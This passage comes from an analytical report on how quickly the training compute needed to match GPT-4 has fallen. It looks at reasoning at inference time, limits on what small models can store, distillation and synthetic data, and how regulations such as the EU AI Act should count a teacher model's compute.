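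A tenfold gain would explain much of the 150-fold fall between GPT-4 and July 2025 on Scher's line for level 20. The remaining 15-fold fall works out to only 3.2-fold a year, compared with 8.6-fold a year for the full fall. This calculation is rough because the tenfold gain comes from models much larger than EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, which probably set the last record.

Shah argues that training compute is no longer a good measure of what a capability costs when a model can use much more compute on each answer. Scher replies that generating answers usually costs little for someone who wants to do harm, citing a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah thinks these costs matter for the most valuable tasks that models can currently do. Both can be right, because running a model for minutes is cheap even with long reasoning, but running it for weeks may not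 be.

For matching GPT-4, the trade is less of a problem than it seems. A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. That is 2.4 billion FLOP per token for EXAONE and 560 billion for GPT-4, if the leaked figure of 280 billion active parameters is right, so EXAONE could write over 200 times as many tokens as GPT-4 and still use less compute. The two Qwen models show the same pattern.

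| | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Active parameters | 72 billion | about 3 billion |
| Tokens written on the index's tests | 8.5 million | 60 million |
| Compute to write them | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Scher's estimate of the price | $3.40 | $38 |

The newer model wrote seven times as many tokens but used less than a third of the compute. The true saving is smaller, because the rule ignores some operations that grow with the length of the text. Scher also found that the two base models were about equally capable before reasoning training. Reasoning therefore put the newer model ahead, but it doesn't explain how Alibaba matched the older one with so much less compute.

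A regulator that wants to know the minimum training compute needed to match a reference model should count reductions that come from longer reasoning. It should also publish how many tokens each model was allowed to use, since a model that needs a million tokens per question to match the reference is less worrying than one that needs a thousand.

### Checking against the price of an answer

The price of running a whole benchmark includes the cost of longer reasoning, so it offers a partial check. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that improved on earlier ones in either price or score, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models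 with public parameters, which many companies can sell access to. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about 3-fold a year.

The range around that figure is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 for competition math. When all public models are included, not just those that improved on earlier ones, GPQA Diamond prices show no fall after the hardware adjustment. The rate also depends on the score. Before any adjustment, GPQA Diamond prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

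Spending more on each answer explains a good part of the progress on GPQA Diamond. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the test constant, scores improved only about half as fast. The effect was much smaller for competition math and for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The researchers suggest that progress on these two owed more to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers during training and doesn't directly raise the cost of using it.

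Estimating the fall in training compute from the fall in the cost of answers requires an assumption about the amount of training data. Inference compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, and training compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens. If developers make a model a third of the size and train it on the same amount of text, training compute falls threefold. If they also use a third as much text, it falls ninefold. A 3-fold yearly fall in the cost of answers is therefore more consistent with training compute falling about 3- to 9-fold a year than 60-fold.

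This is only a weak check. Prices also fall when companies learn to serve more customers per chip, which has nothing to do with training. In the table above, the price of running the newer Qwen model rose while its compute fell. And *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that most of the 3-fold fall comes from small models learning from ever better large ones, so help from stronger models may affect the price data as well as the benchmark scores.

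### What a small model can know

Reasoning can help a small model solve a math problem, but it can't recover an obscure date or chemical property that the model never stored. At 16 bits each, EXAONE's parameters take up 2.4 gigabytes, which must hold facts as well as grammar, reasoning and everything else the model has learned. GPT-4's would take up 3.6 terabytes if the leaked parameter count is right. Nobody knows what share of either model's capacity goes to facts, but EXAONE should recall far fewer rare facts than GPT-4, whatever their scores on an index that mostly measures other skills. In a fair test, both models would answer thousands of short questions about obscure facts without multiple-choice options or search.

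If GPT-4's knowledge is part of what a regulator wants matched, limits on storage put a floor under the training compute. The model needs enough parameters to hold the facts, and it must read enough text to learn them. Suppose, as an invented example, that matching GPT-4's recall takes 100 billion bits of facts, that a model stores 2 bits per parameter, and that it must read 10 trillion tokens to meet each fact often enough. It then needs 50 billion parameters and

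6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That floor is 30 times the 10²³ FLOP estimated for EXAONE, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token would need only 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If its developer also fit the facts into a tenth as much text, 3 × 10²² FLOP would be enough. Halving the number of facts halves both the parameters and the text needed, which cuts the compute to a quarter.

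The floor is more useful for ruling out extreme extrapolations. The 60-fold rate gives 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for November 2026. With DeepMind's recommended balance of about 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train a model with 200 million parameters, which hold at most 400 megabytes. Such a model might pass a narrow reasoning test, but it could hardly match GPT-4's knowledge of the 57 subjects in MMLU.

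Current models of moderate size may still have unused capacity. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Meta used a similar amount of compute to train each model, but trained the smaller one on far more text.

The floor also depends on whether the model can look things up. With a search engine or an encyclopedia, a small model needs to store much less, and someone planning to misuse it would probably provide both. The knowledge needed for a particular harm may also be a tiny part of the knowledge stored in GPT-4. A regulator worried about such a harm should test for it directly, with search allowed, and shouldn't count on storage limits to keep the training compute high.

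## How much do distillation and synthetic data lower the measured cost?

Many of the small models that score as well as GPT-4 probably had help from larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. Developers also use models to write or rewrite ordinary training text, and call the result synthetic data. In both cases, the usual compute count covers only the student's own training. Benchmark matching therefore estimates the compute needed with a teacher's help, which is less than the compute needed without it.

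### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, a model sees one correct token at each position. A teacher model can instead supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and the sentence "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful…". BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and smaller ones to many other sensible words, such as "future" and "story", whereas a web page containing the sentence would show the student model only one of them.

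The training program adjusts the student to minimize

−Σ *t*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ

where *t*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *s*ᵢ is the student's. In ordinary training, *t*ᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others.

If the correct probability of "life" as the next word is 20%, a model that learns from single continuations would need about 400 examples of the same context to estimate it to within 2 percentage points. With distillation, a single example includes the teacher's estimate of that probability. Real contexts rarely repeat and models generalize between similar ones, so the actual saving is much smaller than 400-fold.

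A developer can compute these probabilities for any teacher whose parameters are public. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only text, or text with a few of the top probabilities. In that case, the student trains on the teacher's written answers as ordinary text. It again learns from one token per position, but the answers focus on the task and include intermediate steps that web pages often skip. The developer can also remove wrong answers before training.

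Alibaba combines the two approaches to train its small models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It first fine-tunes the student on teachers' answers. The student then generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. This second step, on-policy distillation, corrects mistakes that the student makes but the teacher's answers would never contain.

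*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why distillation can take so much less compute than reinforcement learning. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries about one bit of information, however long the answer is. A teacher model gives a target for every token, so a 5,000-token answer comes with 5,000 targets. The guide reports that one variant of on-policy distillation matched a standard reinforcement-learning method with 50 to 100 times less compute.

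Teachers can also improve the text for the main training run. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba used one Qwen2.5 model to extract text from PDF documents and another to clean it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 models generated trillions more as textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Rewriting can remove menus, adverts and scanning errors while keeping a source's facts, and it can state a fact in several ways. One of those ways may be the question format used in benchmarks, so some of the apparent reduction in compute may come from the benchmark training described in the previous section.

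The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 86.1% on MMLU and 91.5% on GSM8K, almost the same as GPT-4's 86.4% and 92.0%. If Alibaba used that model to write the text, even Qwen3's main training run used output from a model comparable to GPT-4.

### DistilBERT and the 3% figure

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, is the standard example of how much distillation saves. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* credits it with 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of the compute. The 97% matches the ratio of their average scores on nine language tests, 77.0 for DistilBERT and 79.5 for BERT. But BERT's predecessor ELMo scored 68.7, so DistilBERT kept about three quarters of BERT's improvement over ELMo. The gap was larger on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, where BERT scored 69.3 and DistilBERT 59.9.

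The 3% figure looks like a mistake. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They give no training time for BERT and instead compare DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained version of BERT. RoBERTa took 1,024 V100s a full day, or about 24,600 chip-hours, and DistilBERT used 2.9% of that. Google's BERT paper reports that the model used as DistilBERT's teacher took four days on 16 of Google's own TPU chips, or about 1,500 chip-hours. The two kinds of chip aren't equally fast, but the saving was probably closer to a factor of 2 than to a factor of 30, and there may have been none.

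Sanh and colleagues also initialized DistilBERT by copying every second layer of its teacher, BERT. When they started from random parameters instead, the average score fell by 3.7 points. Removing the teacher's probabilities from the training objective lowered the score by 3.0 points. Copying layers therefore mattered at least as much as training on the teacher's probabilities, but it requires a teacher of similar design whose parameters are available.

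### A scaling law for distillation

Better evidence comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Their losses followed

*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *g* × (*A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β)^γ

*g* = *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*L*ₜ / (*d*₁*L*₀))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁)

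- *L*ₛ is the student's loss and *L*ₜ is the teacher's.
- *N* and *D* are the student's parameters and training tokens.
- *L*₀ is the loss the student would reach with the same *N* and *D* in ordinary training.
- The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

The bracketed term containing *N* and *D* shrinks as it does in DeepMind's formula, so the loss of a large student trained on a lot of text approaches the teacher's. The factor *g* represents how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher gets better. A better teacher helps at first, because *L*ₜ falls faster than the second term grows. Past a certain point, the second term grows faster than *L*ₜ falls, and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

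The formula fits the experiments to within about 1%. However, some students ended up with a lower loss than their teachers, which the formula rules out because its second term is always positive.

Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation beats ordinary training only under two conditions. First, the student's compute or data must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size; with enough of either, ordinary training catches up. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, spending the whole budget on ordinary training of the student always gives a lower loss. Busbridge and colleagues note that any other result would be strange, since it would mean that training through another model beats optimizing for the text directly.

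A developer without access to a strong model can't make up for that by training its own teacher without using a lot of compute, at least when the target is a given loss. Distillation therefore lowers the teacher-assisted cost but barely changes the independent cost.

The threshold also matters for the tiny models that set compute records. If EXAONE 4.0 1.2B read trillions of tokens, it was probably past the point where imitating a teacher's probabilities in the main run still lowers the loss. This extrapolates well beyond 512 billion tokens, and developers seem to find the method worthwhile. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that they increasingly use distillation to pretrain the best small models. One possible reason is that the law predicts loss on web text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the law covers only training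 on existing text, so it has little bearing on distillation in post-training, where students learn from answers to specific tasks.

Newer experiments suggest that a teacher can be weaker than its student and still help. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) mixes the teacher's probabilities with ordinary training. With the best mix, the student improved even when the teacher was smaller or had been trained on less text, although better teachers generally helped more. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which small teachers helped larger students, while the gains from stronger teachers levelled off or reversed. An independent developer may use weaker models, so it could get some of these gains. However, it would also need compute for the weak teacher, which a comparison at equal student training leaves out.

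### Learning to reason from a teacher's answers

The largest measured savings are in post-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned on a teacher model's answers. The test is AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school math students.

| | Score on AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | |
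| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours, but this barely changes the model's total training compute. The main run on 36 trillion tokens took about 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the GPUs were as fast as the H100s in the earlier cost estimates, the 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.5% of the main run. Replacing reinforcement learning with distillation therefore saved a little over 1% of the total.

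Distillation's larger effect on the cost of matching an old model is indirect. It raises the score of a given base model, so a developer can reach the target with a smaller one. For example, DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes fine-tuning several open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written out. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a base model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning.

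The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, about three times the 9.3% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%. Distillation had transferred a way of solving math problems, but a model of that size couldn't store all of GPT-4o's knowledge. EXAONE is about as small, so it may also match GPT-4 on some subjects and fall short on others.

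A student model can need very few examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a Gemini reasoning model's answers to 1,000 questions, selected from a collection of 59,000. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they made it reason for longer. (The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points.) Training on all 59,000 questions took over 50 times as long and gave similar results.

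The thousand examples probably taught the model to use what it had already learned, since so few can hardly teach a model mathematics. Fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, while training the base model took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The costs of a few dollars reported in headlines about reasoning models therefore cover only the fine-tuning.

### Textbooks written by models

Microsoft's Phi models show how synthetic data can reduce the compute used in the main training run. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. It learned from web code that a classifier selected for educational value, and from textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote. After training with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, it solved 50.6% of the HumanEval tasks. GPT-4 solved 67.0% with about 50,000 times as much training compute. Before the final round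 of training on the exercises, which were short programming tasks much like those in HumanEval, phi-1 solved only 29%.

The 14-billion-parameter phi-4, from December 2024, is a closer match for GPT-4. It was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, more than half of them from text that models, mostly GPT-4o, had generated or rewritten. Training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Microsoft reports 84.8% on MMLU, just below GPT-4, and 82.6% on HumanEval, well above it. Phi-4 also scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions and competition math, so a student model can exceed its teacher on some tests.

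On SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, phi-4 got 3.0% right and GPT-4o got 39.4%. Part of the gap is because Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline when unsure, but the gap also fits the limits on storage described in the previous section. Model-written textbooks concentrate on common knowledge and reasoning, and they save compute partly by leaving the rest out.

Synthetic data does not always reduce training compute by much. According to Alibaba, each ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) Qwen3 base model, whose training data included trillions of synthetic tokens, performs about as well as a Qwen2.5 model roughly twice its size. But the Qwen3 models were trained on twice as much text, so the training compute is nearly the same. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 took only about 10% less than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The smaller model does take less compute to run. It also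 performs about as well even though DeepMind's formula would have predicted a slightly higher loss, so the data or methods did improve. Alibaba reports that the mixture-of-experts versions need only a fifth of the active parameters, which would account for much of the elevenfold fall between the two Qwen models compared earlier.

### Do distilled models explain the fall in compute?

In the main analysis by Ho and colleagues, the estimated yearly fall is 6-fold without distilled models and 5-fold with them, a difference well within the error of either number. If teacher models explained most of the measured fall, excluding distilled models should have made it slower. The test isn't very sensitive, however, because the analysis follows methods among the most capable models at each date, and Ho and colleagues suspect that many distilled models are smaller, less capable versions of those models.

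A regulator is interested in models that reach an old score with little compute, and many distilled models are built to do that. Using a regression on the ECI, an AI Futures Model developer estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 20-fold a year, with or without distilled models. Among models that set a record for compute efficiency at release, however, excluding distilled models lowered the estimate from about 30-fold to about 8-fold a year.

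Both results can be right. Suppose 15 of a hypothetical 100 models are distilled, including 5 of the 10 record-setters. Removing the distilled models would hardly change a trend line fitted to all 100, but it could completely change one fitted only to the record-setters.

Taken at face value, the 30-fold and 8-fold annual rates differ by a factor of 3.75, which compounds to about 22 from March 2023 to July 2025. If using teacher models reduced EXAONE's training compute by that factor, to the estimated 10²³ FLOP, a developer without them would have needed about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match GPT-4, a tenth of GPT-4's own training compute.

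The factor of 22 is a possible size for the teachers' contribution, but the data are also consistent with a much smaller one. Ho and colleagues also calculated rates for the models with the best methods at each date, which are nearly the same group of record-setters, and including the distilled models made almost no difference. When the effect of compute was estimated from the Llama family, the rate was 8-fold without them and 9-fold with them. It was 4-fold either way with Llama 2 and 30-fold either way with Llama 3.1. The regression re-estimates the effect of compute whenever the set of models changes, and with so few record-setters, that alone could produce a large drop.

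### Undisclosed teachers

Any such filter removes only the models that researchers know are distilled. Ho and colleagues note that companies often don't disclose distillation, and that even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Most recent models probably trained on some synthetic data, and nobody has a principled threshold for how much should disqualify a model.

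Developers with little compute have the most to gain from distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on the outputs of a richer company's model as one of three main ways for them to catch up, along with copying its innovations and finding better methods first. The richer company's terms may forbid this, which gives developers a reason not to disclose it. ARI's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, an explainer from a US policy group, describes reports, still unproven, that Microsoft researchers saw data being extracted suspiciously through OpenAI accounts in late 2024, possibly by people linked to DeepSeek.

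A model distilled from an undisclosed teacher is counted as "not distilled" and makes that group look more efficient than it is. Comparing the two groups therefore tends to understate how much teachers help. Epoch AI doubts in its review that synthetic data can explain the fast rates, because some studies still find fast rates after trying to exclude distilled models. But those studies may have missed some distilled models, which weakens the objection.

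### Better data without a stronger model

Teacher models are only one source of better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that improvements in data of all kinds explain a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress. In his experience, few recent changes to models or training methods have had a massive effect. The main ones he names are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage added between the main training run and post-training, and both depend heavily on the right datasets. He thinks most other changes, such as finer-grained experts, have had a tiny effect compared with better data.

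Epoch AI's review mentions that the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending suggests that the data helps, since companies would hardly pay that much otherwise, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

The experiments in *pretraining progress is mostly data* support him more directly, at small scale. Their oldest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. Most of the 1.57-fold yearly saving came from such changes, which mainly concern how to select text from the web, and an independent developer can do that too.

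Millidge's view may be compatible with the work of Gundlach and colleagues, even though they accounted for almost the entire historical gain without any change in data. They measured loss on ordinary text, as did the older study they set out to explain. Carefully selecting textbooks and worked problems can raise test scores a lot without making a model much better at predicting an average web page.

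Estimates of the saving from data are still rough. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses at why nanochat matched GPT-2 for a 600th of the price, crediting better data with a factor of 8, cheaper hardware with 6, better learning algorithms with 5 and code optimizations with 2.5. A factor of 8 over seven years is a factor of about 1.35 a year. The post attributes the data gain to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Hugging Face built it with a classifier trained on ratings by Llama 3 70B, so a strong model helped choose the text, though people wrote it. Under a strict definition, a developer who uses FineWeb-Edu isn't independent.

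### AI-written text on the web

A model can also learn from strong models without its developer choosing a teacher. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted its answers in articles, forums and code repositories, and anyone who crawls the web collects them. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added synthetic data to its base model's training. But it had found web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, and it acknowledged that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

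If even one token in a thousand of a 15-trillion-token crawl came from a chatbot, the crawl would contain 15 billion chatbot tokens, many times what GPT-3.5 wrote for phi-1. This text is scattered and often poor, so it surely helps less per token than textbooks written for training. How much compute it saves is unclear.

Whether to count strong models' output on the web as outside help depends on why the regulator wants the estimate. The owners of these models can close their services to a developer, but they can't take back output already on the web, and the developer would still benefit from it. An estimate for that developer should therefore allow training on a current web crawl. If the regulator instead wants to know how much the field has learned about training, the estimate should exclude current crawls.

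For the second purpose, a regulator could use web text collected before November 2022 and select it without using a strong model. GPT-4 is a convenient reference because, according to OpenAI, most of its training data ended in September 2021, so the older text covers the same period. The regulator could train two ladders of small models, one on the old text and one on the best data available now, to measure how much less compute the newer data require. Some of that saving would come from better selection of human text, so the regulator would need a third ladder, trained on old text selected with current methods, to isolate that part. The saving could still be quite different at the scale of GPT-4.

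## How should the teacher model's compute be counted?

The usual compute count for a distilled model leaves out the work of running its teacher and of training that teacher. A fuller count has three terms:

Total compute = *C*ₛ + 2 × *N*ₜ × *D* + *s* × *C*ₜ

- *C*ₛ is the compute used to train the student.
- *N*ₜ is the teacher's number of active parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens it processes to make the student's training data.
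- *C*ₜ is the compute used to train the teacher, and *s* is the share of it charged to the student, from 0 to 1.

The middle term uses 2 FLOP per parameter because the teacher only makes predictions. *D* is usually larger than the amount of unique text the student trains on, because a teacher that rewrites a web page processes both the original and the new version. Developers also discard much of what a teacher generates. For Qwen3's first reasoning examples, Alibaba used an earlier model, QwQ-32B, to generate several answers to each question, then removed those that were wrong, repetitive or obvious guesses.

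If the teacher generates each token once and the student trains on it once, generating the text takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a student the size of EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, it would take almost nine times as much. The teacher-assisted cost excludes this compute, so it can be far below what a project used. The gap narrows if the student trains on the same text several times, since the teacher generates it only once.

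### Choosing the teacher's share

A share of zero leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total, because that training would have happened anyway. This fits a developer who downloads an open model or pays for access to a closed one.

Counting the teacher's full training compute measures how much training someone had to do before the student could exist. Teachers often have teachers of their own, so the sum can include many training runs, and each should be counted only once. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the reasoning model R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out R1's training. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so adding the full compute of both would count the base model's training twice.

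A third option is to divide the teacher's training compute among all its uses. If a teacher has ten students, each could count a tenth. The split could also be by tokens, so that a student that received 100 billion of the 10 trillion tokens a teacher ever generated would count 1%. This is a reasonable way for a company to work out what each of its models cost. It works poorly for a regulator, because a student's share keeps falling as the teacher is put to new uses, and nobody knows the final share when the student is released. A company could also reduce every share by releasing a few extra students that nobody needs.

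### The two Qwen models again

The share of the teacher's compute that is counted makes a large difference for Scher's pair of Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP). The newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 80.4% with reasoning on the AIME 2024 math competition, compared with 18.9% for the older model.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* confirms that Alibaba distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B from larger models. In the on-policy stage, the teacher was either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, but Alibaba doesn't specify which one taught each student.

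Both teachers took far more compute than the student. All Qwen3 models read about 36 trillion tokens, and Qwen3-235B-A22B has 22 billion active parameters, so its main training run took

6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher added 10% to both of his estimates to allow for post-training. With the same addition, this teacher took 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-32B took more, 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token.

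| What the count includes | Total for Qwen3-30B-A3B | Saving over Qwen2.5-72B | Saving as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 11-fold | 46-fold |
| Student and a seventh of Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.6-fold | 16-fold |
| Student and all of Qwen3-235B-A22B | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Student and all of Qwen3-32B | 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | almost none | almost none |

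(Alibaba distilled six Qwen3 models and also released the large one as a product, which makes seven uses.)

The table leaves out the compute used to produce the training data. This was small for the final stage of distillation. Alibaba reports 1,800 GPU-hours for its 8-billion-parameter model, which is about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier and well under 1% of the student's training compute. Generating text with Qwen2.5 models for the main training run could have taken more, but Alibaba doesn't give the exact number of tokens or the sizes of those models. If a 72-billion-parameter model processed 5 trillion tokens, it used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as training the student. Splitting that across all eight Qwen3 models adds 12% to the student's total.

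Counting the Qwen3 teacher's compute in full removes most of the saving in compute, but much of that saving existed before the teacher was used to train the student. Scher found that the two base models were already close in capability, though the newer one scored 5 points lower on MMLU.

### Why a full charge overstates the independent cost

For the Qwen pair, counting all of the teacher's training compute overestimates what an independent reproduction would need. The target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 18.9% on AIME 2024, while the teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 85.7%. A weaker teacher would be enough to produce a student that matches the target.

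If the teacher itself matches the reference model, counting all of its training compute plus the student's overstates the compute needed, because a developer who trained that teacher has already reached the target and doesn't need a student. If the teacher had no outside help, its training compute is an upper bound on the compute needed to reproduce the capability independently, and adding the student's compute only loosens that bound.

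Suppose, as an invented example, that EXAONE 4.0 1.2B learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher trained on 13 trillion tokens. Training the teacher would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student about 10²³. If the teacher also matched GPT-4 and had been trained only on human-written text, the compute needed to match GPT-4 independently would be at most 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of GPT-4's compute. The amount needed could be much lower, because the teacher was probably better than GPT-4 too.

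A larger teacher may not produce a better student. In one experiment in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, the researchers trained teachers with 3.8 billion and 8.0 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. They tried only one mix of distillation and ordinary training, and the smaller teacher's student did better on the tests. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, training the larger teacher took 1.4 × 10²² FLOP and training the smaller one took 6.8 × 10²¹. Counting the teacher's full training compute would therefore add about twice as much to the worse student's total as to the better student's.

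Counting all of the teacher's training compute doesn't work when the reference model is one of the teachers. If a developer trains a student on GPT-4's answers, the total includes GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and can never fall below it, however good training methods become. The Qwen pair may have a similar problem. If Qwen2.5-72B wrote some of Qwen3's training text and its full training compute is counted, the estimated compute needed to match Qwen2.5-72B would exceed the compute used to train it.

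The sum can also underestimate the compute an independent developer would need, because it omits the compute of any undisclosed model that taught one of the teachers. So unless the original developer has documented every model that contributed, the sum is neither an estimate of that compute nor a safe upper bound on it.

### What existing rules count

The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model but does not specify where the count starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should apply the Act's compute threshold. According to *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, from the trade news site PPC Land, developers must count all computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including pre-training,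 fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

That covers the first two terms of the formula. It is less clear whether it covers the third, the compute used to train the teacher, because that training contributes to the student's parameters only indirectly. Casper and colleagues read the Commission's earlier draft as also counting teacher models used for distillation. For a student of Qwen3-235B-A22B, counting the teacher's training adds 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the EU's threshold.

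The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published its own counting guidelines in 2024. Casper and colleagues criticize them for leaving a "distillation loophole", because a developer can train a model on a teacher's output without counting the teacher. They propose these rules instead:

- A developer counts all the compute it spent on the way to the final system, including the preparation of data and the training of teachers.
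- Open resources that it obtained for free don't count. Records of how others made them are often poor, and anyone can use them anyway.
- Regulators may want an exception for the developer's own recent releases, for instance those from the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count.
- Work that only reduces risks to society doesn't count, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable.
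- The developer may estimate what it can't measure, but has to submit an itemized report with the calculation and reasons for each entry.

They count companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which stops partners from dividing a project to stay below a threshold.

These rules would treat the same student differently depending on who trained it. Another company could download Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba released under a licence that permits free use, and produce an identical Qwen3-30B-A3B. That company would count 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP plus the compute for running the teacher. Alibaba would also count the teacher's training, for a total of 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba would probably have to add Qwen2.5 as well, since work on Qwen3 must have begun within six months of Qwen2.5's release. If the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 generated some of the training text, the total would reach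 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A student with 3 billion active parameters would then exceed the EU's threshold, although none of the three training runs exceeds it individually.

This may be a defensible way to assign responsibility, because Alibaba controlled the whole chain. But it doesn't work as a measure of how much compute it takes to reach a capability, because the two identical models have the same capability.

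The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, extended its duties to models distilled from a model it already covered, rather than adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Lawmakers have since amended the act, so that wording may not have survived. Such a rule avoids having to decide what share of the teacher's compute to count, but it misses any student whose teacher fell below the threshold, however capable that teacher was.

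A developer that buys answers from a closed model may not know how many parameters the teacher has. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from its market price. Companies sold Qwen2.5-72B's output for about $0.40 per million tokens, so a trillion tokens would cost $400,000. At $2.50 per H100-hour, that pays for 160,000 hours, or about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed assumed for training. The formula gives 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The price-based estimate is therefore 1.6 times too high here, but the error could be much larger for a closed model with a high profit margin. Partly for this reason, Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for money and compute, since an auditor can check the bill even if the compute is unknown.

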